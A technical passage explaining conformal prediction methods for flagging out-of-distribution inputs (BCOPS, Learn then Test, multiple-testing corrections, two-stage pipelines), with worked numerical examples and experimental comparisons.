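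These rates came from $\alpha = 0.0005$, so the coverage target was 99.95%. The small shortfall is within chance variation. Detection can be high at such a small $\alpha$ only if the OOD inputs are easy to separate from the known classes, as they evidently were here.

### Estimating the detection rate without OOD labels

Raising $\alpha$ shrinks every acceptance region, so the detection rate rises as the coverage guarantee weakens. To choose $\alpha$ sensibly, a user would like to know the detection rate at each level, but nobody has labelled the OOD inputs. Guan and Tibshirani estimate it by subtraction. Suppose the method flags $N_\varnothing$ of $N$ test inputs. Let $\hat\gamma_k$ be the share of class $k$ that it flags, estimated from labelled examples, and let $\hat\pi_k$ be an estimate of the class's share of the test data. The estimated detection rate is

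$$\hat\gamma = \frac{N_\varnothing - N\sum_k \hat\pi_k \hat\gamma_k}{N\left(1 - \sum_k \hat\pi_k\right)}.$$

The numerator is the number of flags minus the expected number of false flags, and the denominator is the estimated number of OOD inputs.

The made-up system described earlier received 1,000 in-distribution pictures and 200 octopuses. Its user sees 1,200 unlabelled pictures and 110 flags. If the user knows that 1,000 of the pictures are in-distribution and that the false flag rate is 5%, then about 50 flags are false. The other 60 must be octopuses, so the detection rate is 60/200, or 30%. The same subtraction gives the share of accepted inputs that are OOD, which Guan and Tibshirani call the false labelling rate. The system accepted 1,090 pictures, of which 950 are in-distribution and the other 140, or 12.8%, are octopuses.

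The difficulty is to find the figure of 1,000. For each class $l$, the method looks for a region $S_l$ that contains much of the class and no OOD inputs. The share of test inputs in this region must then satisfy

$$P_{\text{test}}(S_l) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde\pi_k P_k(S_l).$$

The test inputs give an estimate of the left side and the labelled data give one of each $P_k(S_l)$, which leaves $K$ linear equations for the $K$ unknown shares. To construct $S_l$, the method takes the learned ratio of $f_l$ to $f_{\text{test}}$ and keeps the values most typical of class $l$, by default leaving out the least typical fifth of the class.

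In a simple version of the calculation, all in-distribution pictures form one class. If a region contains 80% of them and no octopuses, and 800 of the 1,200 test pictures fall inside it, then the test set contains 800/0.8 = 1,000 in-distribution pictures.

The estimates of the class shares converge to the true values if the equations have a unique solution, the densities are well behaved and no OOD inputs fall in any of the regions. This last condition is the separation assumption. Guan and Tibshirani also derive the error when it fails. The error is proportional to the share of OOD inputs and depends on how often they fall in the regions.

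Suppose 40 of the 200 octopuses look familiar enough to fall in the region, so that it contains 840 pictures. The user estimates that 840/0.8 = 1,050 pictures are in-distribution and only 150 are octopuses. The expected number of false flags becomes 52.5, so the estimated detection rate is 57.5/150, or 38%, but the true rate is 30%. The estimated share of octopuses among accepted pictures is 8.5%, but the true share is 12.8%. Both errors make the detector look better than it is, because the user counts octopuses that closely resemble familiar animals as in-distribution, and those octopuses are hard to detect.

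The estimates were close to the true rates in the simulation and on the digits. For the network data, Guan and Tibshirani chose $\alpha$ to give an estimated detection rate of 95%, and the actual rate was 97.3%. They also suggest other criteria, such as keeping the false labelling rate below 10% or minimising the sum of that rate and $\alpha$. The coverage proof is for an $\alpha$ fixed in advance, so it doesn't strictly apply when $\alpha$ is chosen from these estimates. With very large calibration sets, the effect on coverage should be small.

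### Steady coverage, variable detection

BCOPS guarantees coverage but can only estimate its detection rate, and the estimate is reliable only with plenty of data and good separation. Wang and Qiao (*Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, 2022) ran BCOPS with random forests 200 times on each of four data sets. They compared it with their own method, the Generalized Prediction Set (GPS), which also trains on unlabelled test data. GPS learns each class's acceptance region directly, by minimising the share of test inputs it accepts while limiting the share of the class it misses.

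| Data | Coverage target | BCOPS coverage, lowest to highest class | BCOPS detection rate | GPS detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated clusters | 95% | 95.7% to 96.6% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Three simulated rings | 99% | 98.7% to 99.4% | 26% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits from postcodes | 99% | 98.5% to 99.6% | 47% | 65% |
| Spoken sounds | 99% | 99.1% to 99.3% | 68% | 98% |

BCOPS coverage falls at most about half a percentage point below its target, and its detection rate ranges from 26% to 77%. Density sets detect only 3% of the unseen postcode digits. The rings are hard for BCOPS because only two of the 100 measurements carry any information.

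Much of the gap between BCOPS and GPS may come from the choice of random forests, since BCOPS can use any classifier. In the same tests, a support vector machine trained against the test data detected more OOD inputs than the forests on all four data sets, and it detected 83% of them on the rings. Coverage is about the same for both classifiers, so a user with no labelled OOD inputs would have trouble telling which is better.

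Errors in the training labels also affect detection more than coverage. De Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones and ran BCOPS with random forests and a 95% coverage target. They used three data sets:

- the two-class simulation of Guan and Tibshirani, with detection averaged over 100 runs;
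- a simulation with ten known classes and one unseen class, each with 500 test inputs;
- MNIST, with 36,017 training images of the digits 0 to 5 and 10,000 test images of all ten digits.

In the first simulation, coverage of both classes stayed stable up to about 40% noise. In the other two data sets, average coverage almost never fell below 95% and rose slightly at low noise levels. But the detection rate dropped sharply in all three data sets within the first 10% of noise, then recovered as noise increased.

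The way BCOPS sets its thresholds probably explains the drop. Suppose 10% of the examples labelled "cat" are really dogs. The threshold for "cat" can exclude only 5% of the examples with that label, so it must be low enough to accept about half of the mislabelled dogs. The cat region then includes many dogs, and probably some octopuses too. Nearly all real cats fall inside it, which would explain the slight rise in coverage.

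At higher noise levels, each labelled class becomes a mixture of all the known classes. The classifiers can still separate this mixture from the OOD inputs, so detection can recover, but the prediction sets would contain many wrong labels. De Farias and de Castro suspect that BCOPS included most or all classes in its sets. A user who checked only coverage would not notice either problem.

### The need for a batch of test data

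BCOPS needs a batch of test inputs, so a user can't run it from scratch on a single picture as it arrives. Each new batch requires two new classifiers per class. The batch must also contain enough similar OOD inputs. In the network data, 3.5% of the test connections amounted to thousands of examples, but one octopus among 1,000 pictures would give a classifier almost nothing to learn from.

Reusing the classifiers from an earlier batch avoids the wait, and coverage still holds because training ended before the new picture arrived. But the detection rate depends on whether the new OOD inputs resemble the old ones. For example, classifiers trained against octopuses may well fail to flag a bicycle as OOD.

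For small batches, Guan and Tibshirani suggest replacing $f_{\text{test}}$ with a mixture of the test and training densities, weighted by sample size. With 10,000 labelled examples and 100 test inputs, the test data would get a weight of only 1%. The score would then be close to the in-sample ratio, which detected only 20% of OOD inputs in the simulation.

Splitting the data makes the shortage worse, since each classifier trains on only half of an already small batch. Han and colleagues' method, CSForest, avoids the split. It grows thousands of decision trees on random samples of the labelled and test data. To compare a test input with a labelled example, it uses only the trees whose samples left out both, so every input can be used for both training and calibration. The guaranteed coverage falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$, although measured coverage stayed close to 95% at $\alpha = 0.05$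 in most of their tests. In the MNIST test with 500 images per digit, CSForest reduced the share of images whose prediction set included a wrong label from 23.7% to 9.1%.

Han and colleagues also tried CSForest with 200 labelled images of each known digit and only five test images of each of the ten digits. It flagged about 40% of the images of unseen digits. About 42% of the images of known digits got a set with at least one wrong label. Density sets, which don't use the test batch, had an average error of about 95%.

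## Learn then Test: two thresholds certified together

Methods that flag inputs through empty prediction sets use a single $\alpha$ to control both coverage and false flags. Learn then Test uses one threshold for flagging and another for set size, and certifies both on the same calibration data. Unlike BCOPS, it needs no batch of test inputs. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents the method as a general recipe for choosing the settings of a frozen model, with OOD detection combined with prediction sets as one example.

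### Two thresholds and two risks

The user starts with a classifier, an OOD score $t(x)$ that is high for strange inputs, and a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$. The threshold $\lambda_1$ decides when to flag, and $\lambda_2$ decides how many labels to include:

$$T_\lambda(x) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } t(x) \ge \lambda_1,\\ \{y : s(x,y) \le \lambda_2\} \cup \{\text{the label with the lowest score}\} & \text{if } t(x) < \lambda_1. \end{cases}$$

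An accepted input always gets at least one label, so an empty set always means that the input was flagged as out-of-distribution. A picture never gets an empty set merely because the classifier gives cat and dog similar scores.

Suppose $s(x,y)$ is the total probability of $y$ and all labels more probable than $y$. A picture with probabilities of 0.52 for cat, 0.31 for dog and 0.09 for deer has scores of 0.52, 0.83 and 0.92. With $\lambda_2 = 0.9$, its prediction set is {cat, dog}. If $\lambda_1 = 0.7$ and a picture of an octopus has an OOD score of 0.8, the system flags it as OOD without using the label scores.

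For a new in-distribution input $X$ with true label $Y$, the two risks are

$$R_1(\lambda) = P(T_\lambda(X) = \varnothing), \qquad R_2(\lambda) = P(Y \notin T_\lambda(X) \mid T_\lambda(X) \ne \varnothing).$$

$R_1$ is the false flag rate. $R_2$ is the miscoverage among accepted inputs, or one minus the coverage among them. The user sets a limit for each, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. Learn then Test returns a pair $\hat\lambda = (\hat\lambda_1, \hat\lambda_2)$ such that

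$$P\big(R_1(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha_1 \text{ and } R_2(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha_2\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

This is a high-probability guarantee, so it needs independent draws. With $\delta = 0.1$, at least nine users in ten get thresholds whose long-run rates meet both limits.

Sometimes no pair of thresholds passes. If the classifier is poor and the limits are strict, the method returns nothing, and the user must relax a limit, collect more calibration data or improve the model.

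Neither risk depends on OOD inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate. The user can still favour detection by choosing the smallest $\lambda_1$ that passes, which flags the most inputs, both in-distribution and OOD. A user with example OOD inputs can also add a third risk, the share of OOD inputs that the system misses.

### Miscoverage among accepted inputs as an average

$R_1$ is the average of a loss that is 1 for a flagged calibration example and 0 for an accepted one, so standard inequalities bound it. $R_2$ is harder to bound because it is a ratio, the probability of accepting an input and missing its label divided by the probability of accepting it. Both probabilities change with $\lambda_1$.

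Multiplying by the denominator turns the condition $R_2 \le \alpha_2$ into

$$P(\text{miss and accepted}) \le \alpha_2\, P(\text{accepted}) = \alpha_2 - \alpha_2\, P(\text{flagged}),$$

and moving the last term to the left gives

$$P(\text{miss and accepted}) + \alpha_2\, P(\text{flagged}) \le \alpha_2.$$

The left side is again an average loss. An accepted example has loss 1 if its set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, while a flagged example has loss $\alpha_2$. Because $\alpha_2$ is the miss rate the user tolerates, flagging an input counts neither for nor against coverage. If flagged examples had zero loss, a system could pass the test by flagging nearly everything.

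For example, the made-up system from the first section flags 50 of 1,000 in-distribution pictures and misses the label for 95 of the other 950, which is exactly 10% of them. Its average loss at $\alpha_2 = 0.1$ is $95/1000 + 0.1 \times 50/1000 = 0.095 + 0.005 = 0.1$, also exactly at the limit.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2023), in *Conformal Prediction*, the published version of their tutorial, work through the same example with a minus sign in place of the plus. They subtract $\alpha_2$ for each flagged example, both in the formula and in the accompanying code, and compare the result with $\alpha_2$. This rewards flagging, because the condition becomes

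$$R_2 \le \alpha_2\, \frac{1 + P(\text{flagged})}{1 - P(\text{flagged})}.$$

With their limits of $\alpha_1 = 0.05$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, a system that flags 5% of in-distribution inputs could have miscoverage of $0.1 \times 1.05/0.95$, or 11.05%. In the made-up system, this would allow 105 misses among the 950 accepted pictures instead of 95. The excess grows with the false flag rate, and at 20% the condition would allow 15% miscoverage. *Learn then Test* has the correct sign, so anyone adapting the tutorial's code should change the subtraction to an addition.

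The rearrangement is useful for any system that may decline to answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues also use it to limit the share of wrong labels among the answers of an ImageNet classifier that either gives its top label or abstains.

### Testing one pair of thresholds

The user lays out a grid of possible pairs before looking at the calibration data, for example 1,001 evenly spaced values of each threshold. The method then starts from the pessimistic assumption that a pair breaks at least one limit. For the pair $\lambda$, the null hypothesis is

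$$H_\lambda:\ R_1(\lambda) > \alpha_1 \ \text{ or } \ R_2(\lambda) > \alpha_2.$$

Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the pair of thresholds, so a small p-value is the desired result here. The conformal p-value in the first section instead tests a single input.

Each limit gets its own p-value. If $m$ of the $n$ calibration examples are accepted and $n-m$ flagged, an exact p-value for the false flag rate is

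$$p_1 = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha_1) \le n - m\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha_1)$ is the number of flags among $n$ examples if each has probability $\alpha_1$. It answers how likely so few flags would be if the true rate were right at the limit. A true rate above the limit makes so few flags less likely still, so under the null hypothesis $P(p_1 \le u) \le u$ for every $u$, which is the definition of a valid p-value.

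The same method works for miscoverage if we look only at the $m$ accepted examples. Given which examples the system accepts, each of them is independently a miss with probability $R_2$. Therefore $p_2 = P(\mathrm{Bin}(m, \alpha_2) \le b)$ is a valid p-value, where $b$ is the number of misses.

The linear form allows other p-values, since every loss lies between 0 and 1. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the average loss on the calibration set is $\hat R$, then

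$$p = \exp\!\big(-2n(\alpha - \hat R)^2\big) \quad \text{when } \hat R < \alpha,$$

and $p = 1$ otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper version, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value:

$$p = \min\Big\{ e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R, \alpha),\, \alpha)},\ \ e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n \hat R \rceil\big) \Big\}, \quad h(a,b) = a \ln\tfrac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\tfrac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The second term is the binomial probability multiplied by $e \approx 2.72$. This factor allows for losses between 0 and 1, such as the loss $\alpha_2$ assigned to a flag.

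To test both limits together, take the larger p-value, $p_\lambda = \max(p_1, p_2)$. The proof is short. If $H_\lambda$ is true, at least one limit is broken. Suppose it is the first. Since the maximum is never smaller than $p_1$,

$$P(p_\lambda \le u) \le P(p_1 \le u) \le u.$$

If the second limit is broken, the same argument works with $p_2$. The two p-values come from the same data, but the argument holds however they depend on each other. It also extends to three or more limits with no correction for their number, because a pair passes only if there is strong evidence that it meets every limit.

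### Correcting for a million tests

A grid with 1,001 values of each threshold has 1,002,001 pairs. If the method tested each pair at level $\delta = 0.1$, some bad pairs would almost certainly pass by chance. It must instead limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability that even one bad pair passes.

If this rate is at most $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every certified pair meets both limits. The user can therefore choose any certified pair, even by looking at the calibration data again. For example, they might choose the pair with the smallest $\lambda_1$ or the one with the smallest average set size.

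The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to do this. It divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs $N$ and certifies each pair with $p_\lambda \le \delta/N$. Each bad pair passes with probability at most $\delta/N$, so the probability that any of them passes is at most $\delta$. This bound holds under any dependence between the p-values.

With a million pairs, the level for each test is about one in ten million. Suppose the calibration set has 8,000 examples and the limits are $\alpha_1 = 0.05$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.01$. Hoeffding's inequality certifies the false flag rate only if the observed rate lies below the limit by

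$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{16.12}{16{,}000}} \approx 0.032.$$

The observed flag rate must therefore be at most 1.8%, or 146 flags. Certifying 1% miscoverage would require an observed miscoverage rate of at most −2.2%, which is impossible. Even a system with no flags and no misses has a p-value of $\exp(-2 \times 8000 \times 0.01^2) = 0.20$. This exceeds $\delta$, so Hoeffding's inequality would fail to certify the 1% limit even if the grid had only one pair.

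Exact binomial p-values do much better. They certify the false flag rate with up to 302 flags among the 8,000 examples (3.8%). If the system flags 300 examples, they certify 1% miscoverage with up to 35 misses among the 7,700 accepted examples (0.45%).

The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses as variable as a coin toss, while an event with probability 1% has a variance 25 times smaller. With no misses or flags, Hoeffding's inequality with the Bonferroni correction would need 80,601 examples to certify $\alpha_2 = 0.01$, while the exact test would need 1,604.

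The tutorial's code uses Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction. With its limit of $\alpha_2 = 0.1$ and 8,000 examples, the observed loss would have to be below 6.8%, a margin wide enough to mask the sign error. Sharper tests remove most of that margin, so the wrong sign could then break the guarantee.

### Testing in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction does not use prior knowledge about which pairs are likely to pass. Pairs with both thresholds high often will, because a high $\lambda_1$ produces few flags and a high $\lambda_2$ produces large sets. Fixed-sequence testing uses this knowledge by having the user order the hypotheses, usually from most to least promising, without using the calibration data. The method then tests each in turn at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first hypothesis it cannot reject.

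The procedure can test a thousand hypotheses, each at level $\delta = 0.1$, and still keep the probability of certifying any bad pair, the family-wise error rate, at or below $\delta$. It stops at the first pair that fails its test, so it can't certify any bad pair without certifying the first bad pair in the order. That pair passes with probability at most $\delta$, which bounds the family-wise error rate. The user doesn't know which pair it is, but the proof only needs its position to be fixed before the data come in.

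The order affects how many pairs pass, but not the guarantee. $R_1$ falls as $\lambda_1$ rises, since a higher threshold flags fewer inputs. *Learn then Test* states the opposite at one point, although its definition of the sets implies that $R_1$ falls. Anyone who followed that statement literally would start with thresholds that flag everything, and the procedure would stop at once without certifying a pair.

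The testing order is usually obvious with one threshold, but with two, the grid of pairs can be tested in many orders. An order that keeps $\lambda_1$ high may never reach the pairs that detect the most octopuses. The user can start several sequences at different points in the grid if each gets an equal share of $\delta$.

Sequential graphical testing, which comes from medical statistics, generalises this idea. Each hypothesis $i$ begins with a share $\delta_i$ of the error budget, and the shares add up to $\delta$. Links with weights $g_{ij}$ determine where a budget goes next. When $p_i \le \delta_i$, the method certifies pair $i$, removes it from the graph and passes its budget along the links:

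$$\delta_j \leftarrow \delta_j + \delta_i\, g_{ij}, \qquad g_{kj} \leftarrow \frac{g_{kj} + g_{ki}\, g_{ij}}{1 - g_{ki}\, g_{ik}}.$$

The second formula reconnects links that ran through the removed pair. The method then looks for another pair whose p-value is within its enlarged budget, and stops when there is none. This procedure is fixed-sequence testing if all of $\delta$ starts on the first pair in a single chain, and Bonferroni if the pairs have equal shares of $\delta$ and no links.

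Moving the budget does not inflate the error. If the method removed all the good pairs and no bad ones, the bad pairs would hold budgets that add up to at most $\delta$. The graph fixes these amounts in advance, since the order of removals makes no difference. Before the first false certificate, the method has removed only good pairs, so each bad pair holds at most the amount it would hold in that case. By the same sum as for Bonferroni, the probability of a false certificate is at most $\delta$.

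For flagging with prediction sets, Angelopoulos and colleagues designed a graph in which each value of $\lambda_1$ has its own row and an equal share of $\delta$. Testing in each row starts at the largest $\lambda_2$ and moves towards smaller sets. If every pair in a row passes, its share of $\delta$ moves to the next row. With 1,001 rows, testing in each starts at a level of about one in 10,000, a thousand times the Bonferroni level.

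The table gives the largest counts that pass with 8,000 calibration examples and $\delta = 0.1$. The last column assumes 300 flags.

| Procedure | Level of each test | Flags that certify $R_1 \le 5\%$ | Misses among 7,700 accepted that certify $R_2 \le 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Hoeffding p-values | 1 in 10 million | 146 (1.8%) | impossible |
| Bonferroni, binomial p-values | 1 in 10 million | 302 (3.8%) | 35 (0.45%) |
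| One budget per row, binomial p-values | 1 in 10,000 | 328 (4.1%) | 46 (0.60%) |
| One fixed sequence, binomial p-values | 1 in 10 | 374 (4.7%) | 65 (0.84%) |

A larger permitted count means a lower $\lambda_1$, and so more detection, or a lower $\lambda_2$, and so smaller sets.

The paper tries two other designs. One starts with the whole budget at the safest corner of the grid and spreads it outwards, which helps if most pairs near that corner pass. Other designs were more powerful in the CIFAR-10 experiment below. The second uses $\delta/2$ on a fixed sequence for $\lambda_1$ alone, takes the smallest value that passes, and then searches for $\lambda_2$ along that row. This is simple and avoids dividing the budget among a thousand rows. But it uses the same data to choose the row and to test the pairs in it, so the order of tests is no longer fixed in advance, and the proof for fixed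 sequences doesn't directly apply. Using fresh calibration data for the second step would fix this.

An alternative to multiple testing is to bound the risk for all thresholds at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived such a bound, but it performed worse than even Bonferroni in their experiments. They also tried a bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the data and is valid only for large samples. For the ImageNet classifier that may abstain, the thresholds chosen by this method exceeded the risk limit in nearly half of the random splits, even with 30,000 calibration images.

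### Risks that go up and down

For a fixed $\lambda_1$, raising $\lambda_2$ can only add labels, so $R_2$ never rises. Raising $\lambda_1$ can move $R_2$ in either direction, because it changes which inputs the system accepts.

Suppose that, of 1,000 in-distribution pictures, the system accepts 900 at $\lambda_1 = 0.6$, and its prediction sets miss the correct label for nine of them. Raising $\lambda_1$ to 0.7 adds 50 pictures with no misses, and raising it to 0.8 adds another 30 with three misses. $R_2$ therefore falls from 1.00% to 0.95%, then rises to 1.22%. It can fall because an unusual picture, such as a cat on a bright orange background, can still be easy to classify.

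Earlier methods for controlling risks, including ordinary conformal prediction, search along one threshold and assume that the risk only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. Learn then Test doesn't need this assumption, because it computes a p-value for each pair of thresholds separately and none of the proofs compares the risks of neighbouring pairs. A bump in the risk can still stop a fixed sequence of tests before it reaches better pairs. Starting at several points reduces this problem.

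### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier ones. They aimed for at most 5% false flags ($\alpha_1 = 0.05$) and at least 99% coverage among accepted images ($\alpha_2 = 0.01$), with $\delta = 0.1$. They used 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for validation, and repeated the random split 1,000 times.

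The nonconformity score was the running total of probabilities described above. The OOD score came from ODIN, an existing detector that improves on one minus the top probability. ODIN first divides the network's outputs by a constant, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities. It then changes the image slightly:

$$w(x) = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ln \hat f_{(1)}(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = 1 - \hat f_{(1)}(w(x)).$$

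Here $\hat f_{(1)}$ is the top probability and $\epsilon = 0.0014$. Every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. This probability tends to grow more for in-distribution images than for others, which widens the gap between them. Learn then Test also rescales the score by hand, but notes that the training data could have set the scale instead. The scale matters because the grid is evenly spaced, so scores crowded into a narrow range would leave only a few useful values of $\lambda_1$.

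The graphical procedure broke at least one limit in about 10% of the splits, which matches $\delta$. However, each check used only 2,000 validation images, so some of the apparent violations could be due to chance, and the true failure rate may be below 10%. For example, a system with a true false flag rate of 4.5% would show more than 5% on about one such set in eight. Even so, observed rates this close to the limits suggest that the procedure is only slightly stricter than the user's limits require.

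To measure detection, the authors used 10,000 ImageNet photographs reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The system flagged more than 99% of them.

This is an easy test. The ImageNet photographs were selected and shrunk differently from the CIFAR-10 images, which can leave traces in the pixels unrelated to their subjects. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are breeds of dog, and "dog" is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If the 10,000 photographs were a representative sample of ImageNet, a system that flags over 99% of them must flag most of the dogs. The system was probably responding to the kind of image at least as much as to unfamiliar content.

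CIFAR-100 would be a harder test because its photographs have the same size and style as CIFAR-10's. The detector that Hein and colleagues tried missed most of the CIFAR-100 photographs, yet it could pass Learn then Test as easily as ODIN.

### Using some of the data to plan the search

A hand-drawn graph works for two thresholds when their effects are mostly understood. Angelopoulos and colleagues also calibrated an object detector with three thresholds and three risks, which concern how many objects it finds, how well it outlines them and how often it includes the right class. All three thresholds affect all three risks, so no testing order is obviously best.

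Split fixed-sequence testing divides the calibration data in two. It uses the first part to compute a p-value for each risk at each combination of thresholds. For each of a series of target values between 0 and 1, it picks the combination whose p-values are all closest to the target. It then tests the chosen combinations in that order on the second part. The method looks for similar p-values because the largest one decides whether a combination passes. Strong evidence about false flags can't make up for weak evidence about coverage, so a combination that gives up some of the first to strengthen the second would be better.

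Pareto Testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2022, develops the same idea. It uses the first part of the data to find the Pareto frontier, the combinations that no other combination beats on one objective without losing on another. It orders these by the strength of the evidence from the first part, then runs a fixed-sequence test on the second. It therefore never tests a pair with both more false flags and larger sets than some alternative. For detection, the objectives could include set size and the number of flags, subject to the two risk limits.

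Splitting leaves less data for testing, but the loss can be small. With 4,000 of the 8,000 examples left to test a single sequence, the exact test certifies a false flag rate of 5% if the observed rate is at most 4.5%. It certifies 1% miscoverage if at most 30 of 3,850 accepted examples (0.78%) are misses. Both limits are better than those for the graph with one budget per row, which uses all 8,000 examples. This advantage depends on the first half producing a good order. If an early pair in the sequence fails, the method certifies little or nothing, regardless of how later pairs would perform.

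### Certified thresholds compared with estimated ones

A user could skip the tests and take the thresholds that just meet both limits on the calibration data. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured the harm from this shortcut in a simpler setting with one threshold. Their models choose among options described in text, such as departments that could handle a customer's message, and return a probability for each. The system acts on a choice only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is meant to guarantee a certain accuracy among the choices acted on. This accuracy requirement is the limit on $R_2$ with a single label in place of a set.

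The 190 evaluations with exchangeable data measured how often each rule violated its guarantee over repeated draws of the calibration set. Choosing the threshold by its estimated accuracy failed in 147 of the evaluations, while Learn then Test succeeded in all of them. In earlier work cited in the paper, one 2026 study found that uncorrected thresholds exceeded their error budget in about half of the settings it tried, and another found failures in 49% to 73% of trials.

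The guarantee somewhat reduces automation. Brom and Weigang also tried a rule that places a lower confidence bound on the accuracy at each threshold and scans the thresholds upwards. On average, this rule acted on more cases than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190 evaluations, and never on fewer. It has no general guarantee, because trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes.

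Learn then Test's success also depended on calibration data that resembled later inputs. On newly collected items, rules based on confidence bounds met their guarantee in only four of six cases, and Learn then Test was among those that failed. For Jev, one of the models, a threshold calibrated in English met a 95% accuracy guarantee in only 8 of 51 other language settings. A shift of this kind could cause a system with two thresholds to violate both limits.

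## Flagging first, then calibrating on the accepted inputs

Learn then Test searches a grid for a pair of thresholds. Many systems use a simpler two-stage pipeline, in which a detector with false flag rate $\alpha_1$ screens the inputs and a conformal predictor with error rate $\alpha_2$ returns a set for each input the detector accepts. Each stage has its own guarantee, but the predictor's guarantee is for in-distribution inputs as a whole, and users see sets only for the accepted ones.

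### What separate calibration guarantees

A new in-distribution picture can go wrong in two ways. The detector flags it with probability at most $\alpha_1$, and its prediction set misses the true label with probability at most $\alpha_2$. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum, so

$$P(\text{accepted and covered}) \ge 1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2.$$

For the pictures that users see, divide the misses by the acceptances:

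$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{miss and accepted})}{P(\text{accepted})} \le \frac{\alpha_2}{1-\alpha_1}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.05$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.10$, the system accepts and covers at least 85% of in-distribution pictures, and at most 10.5% of the accepted ones are misses. Both bounds hold even if the two errors are dependent, so both stages can use the same calibration data.

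Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu prove the first bound for the intersection of any two conformal sets. It applies to a detector if we treat the detector as returning all labels for an accepted input and none for a flagged one. They note that the bound is exact only when the two errors never occur on the same input. The table shows how much overlap between the errors matters for 1,000 in-distribution pictures, of which the detector flags 50 and the prediction sets would miss the true label for 100.

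| Overlap between the errors | Misses among the 950 accepted | Accepted and covered |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 flagged pictures would have been misses | 50 (5.3%) | 900 |
| The errors are independent | 95 (10.0%) | 855 |
| No flagged picture would have been a miss | 100 (10.5%) | 850 |

A user can keep misses to at most 10% of accepted inputs, whatever the overlap, by calibrating the sets at $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1) = 0.095$. With 1,000 calibration examples, this moves the threshold from the 901st smallest score to the 906th, so the sets barely grow.

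A system that accepts few inputs needs a much larger correction. If it accepts only 20%, the bound allows half of the accepted sets to miss, and the corrected level is 0.02. Large errors of this kind do occur. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug discovery data in which the sets had a target error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong.

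### Calibrating only on accepted inputs

A sharper method runs the detector on the calibration set too.

1. Fix the flag threshold using data outside the calibration set. This step needs no labels, so unlabelled in-distribution pictures are enough.
2. Run the detector on the $n$ labelled calibration examples and discard those it flags. Suppose $m$ remain.
3. Set $\hat q$ to the $k$-th smallest nonconformity score among these $m$ examples, where $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha_2) \rceil$.
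4. Flag a new input or, if the detector accepts it, return the labels with scores of at most $\hat q$.

Coverage among accepted inputs is then at least $1-\alpha_2$, with no correction for $\alpha_1$. To prove this, add the new example, with its true label, to the $n$ calibration examples. Since the flag threshold is fixed, the detector's decision on each example depends on that example alone. Now condition on which of the $n+1$ examples it accepts, and suppose the new one is among them. Swapping two accepted examples doesn't change this pattern of decisions, and by exchangeability it doesn't change the joint distribution either. The $m+1$ accepted examples are therefore still exchangeable with one another, and the usual rank proof applies to them. Without ties,

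$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \text{ accepted},\, m) = \frac{k}{m+1} \ge 1-\alpha_2.$$

This holds for every $m$, so it also holds on average, and coverage exceeds its target by less than $1/(m+1)$. Ties can only raise coverage.

Flagging removes about $\alpha_1 n$ of the calibration examples. With $n = 1000$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, about 950 remain, and the standard deviation of long-run coverage across users rises only from 0.95 to 0.97 percentage points. Step 1 can use up more examples. A user with no spare pictures might use 500 of the 1,000 to set the flag threshold, which leaves about 475 for the sets and raises the standard deviation to 1.37 points. A system that accepts very few inputs can run out of calibration examples, and its sets then contain every label.

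The sets are often smaller than with the corrected level. If the detector accepts 950 of 1,000 calibration examples, $\hat q$ is the 856th smallest accepted score. If the 50 flagged examples have the highest scores, $\hat q$ is also the 856th smallest score overall, well below the 901st that ordinary calibration would use. If the flagged examples have the lowest scores, $\hat q$ is the 906th smallest overall, the same as with the corrected level. The method therefore adapts to how much the two errors overlap, while the corrected level is always set for the worst case.

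### When the calibration data also set the flag threshold

The proof fails if the user sets the flag threshold using the calibration examples, because the new input doesn't affect the threshold. Suppose a user has 19 calibration pictures and flags a new picture when it is stranger than all of them. This is the conformal p-value rule at $\alpha_1 = 0.05$. None of the 19 pictures is stranger than all 19, so the user keeps them all. For 90% coverage, the user then sets $\hat q$ to the 18th smallest nonconformity score.

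But when the new picture is accepted, the strangest of the 20 is always a calibration picture. If the strangest pictures are the easiest to classify, the new picture can't have the lowest nonconformity score. Its rank is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 20, and its set contains the true label for ranks up to 18. Coverage is therefore 17/19, or 89.5%, just below the target.

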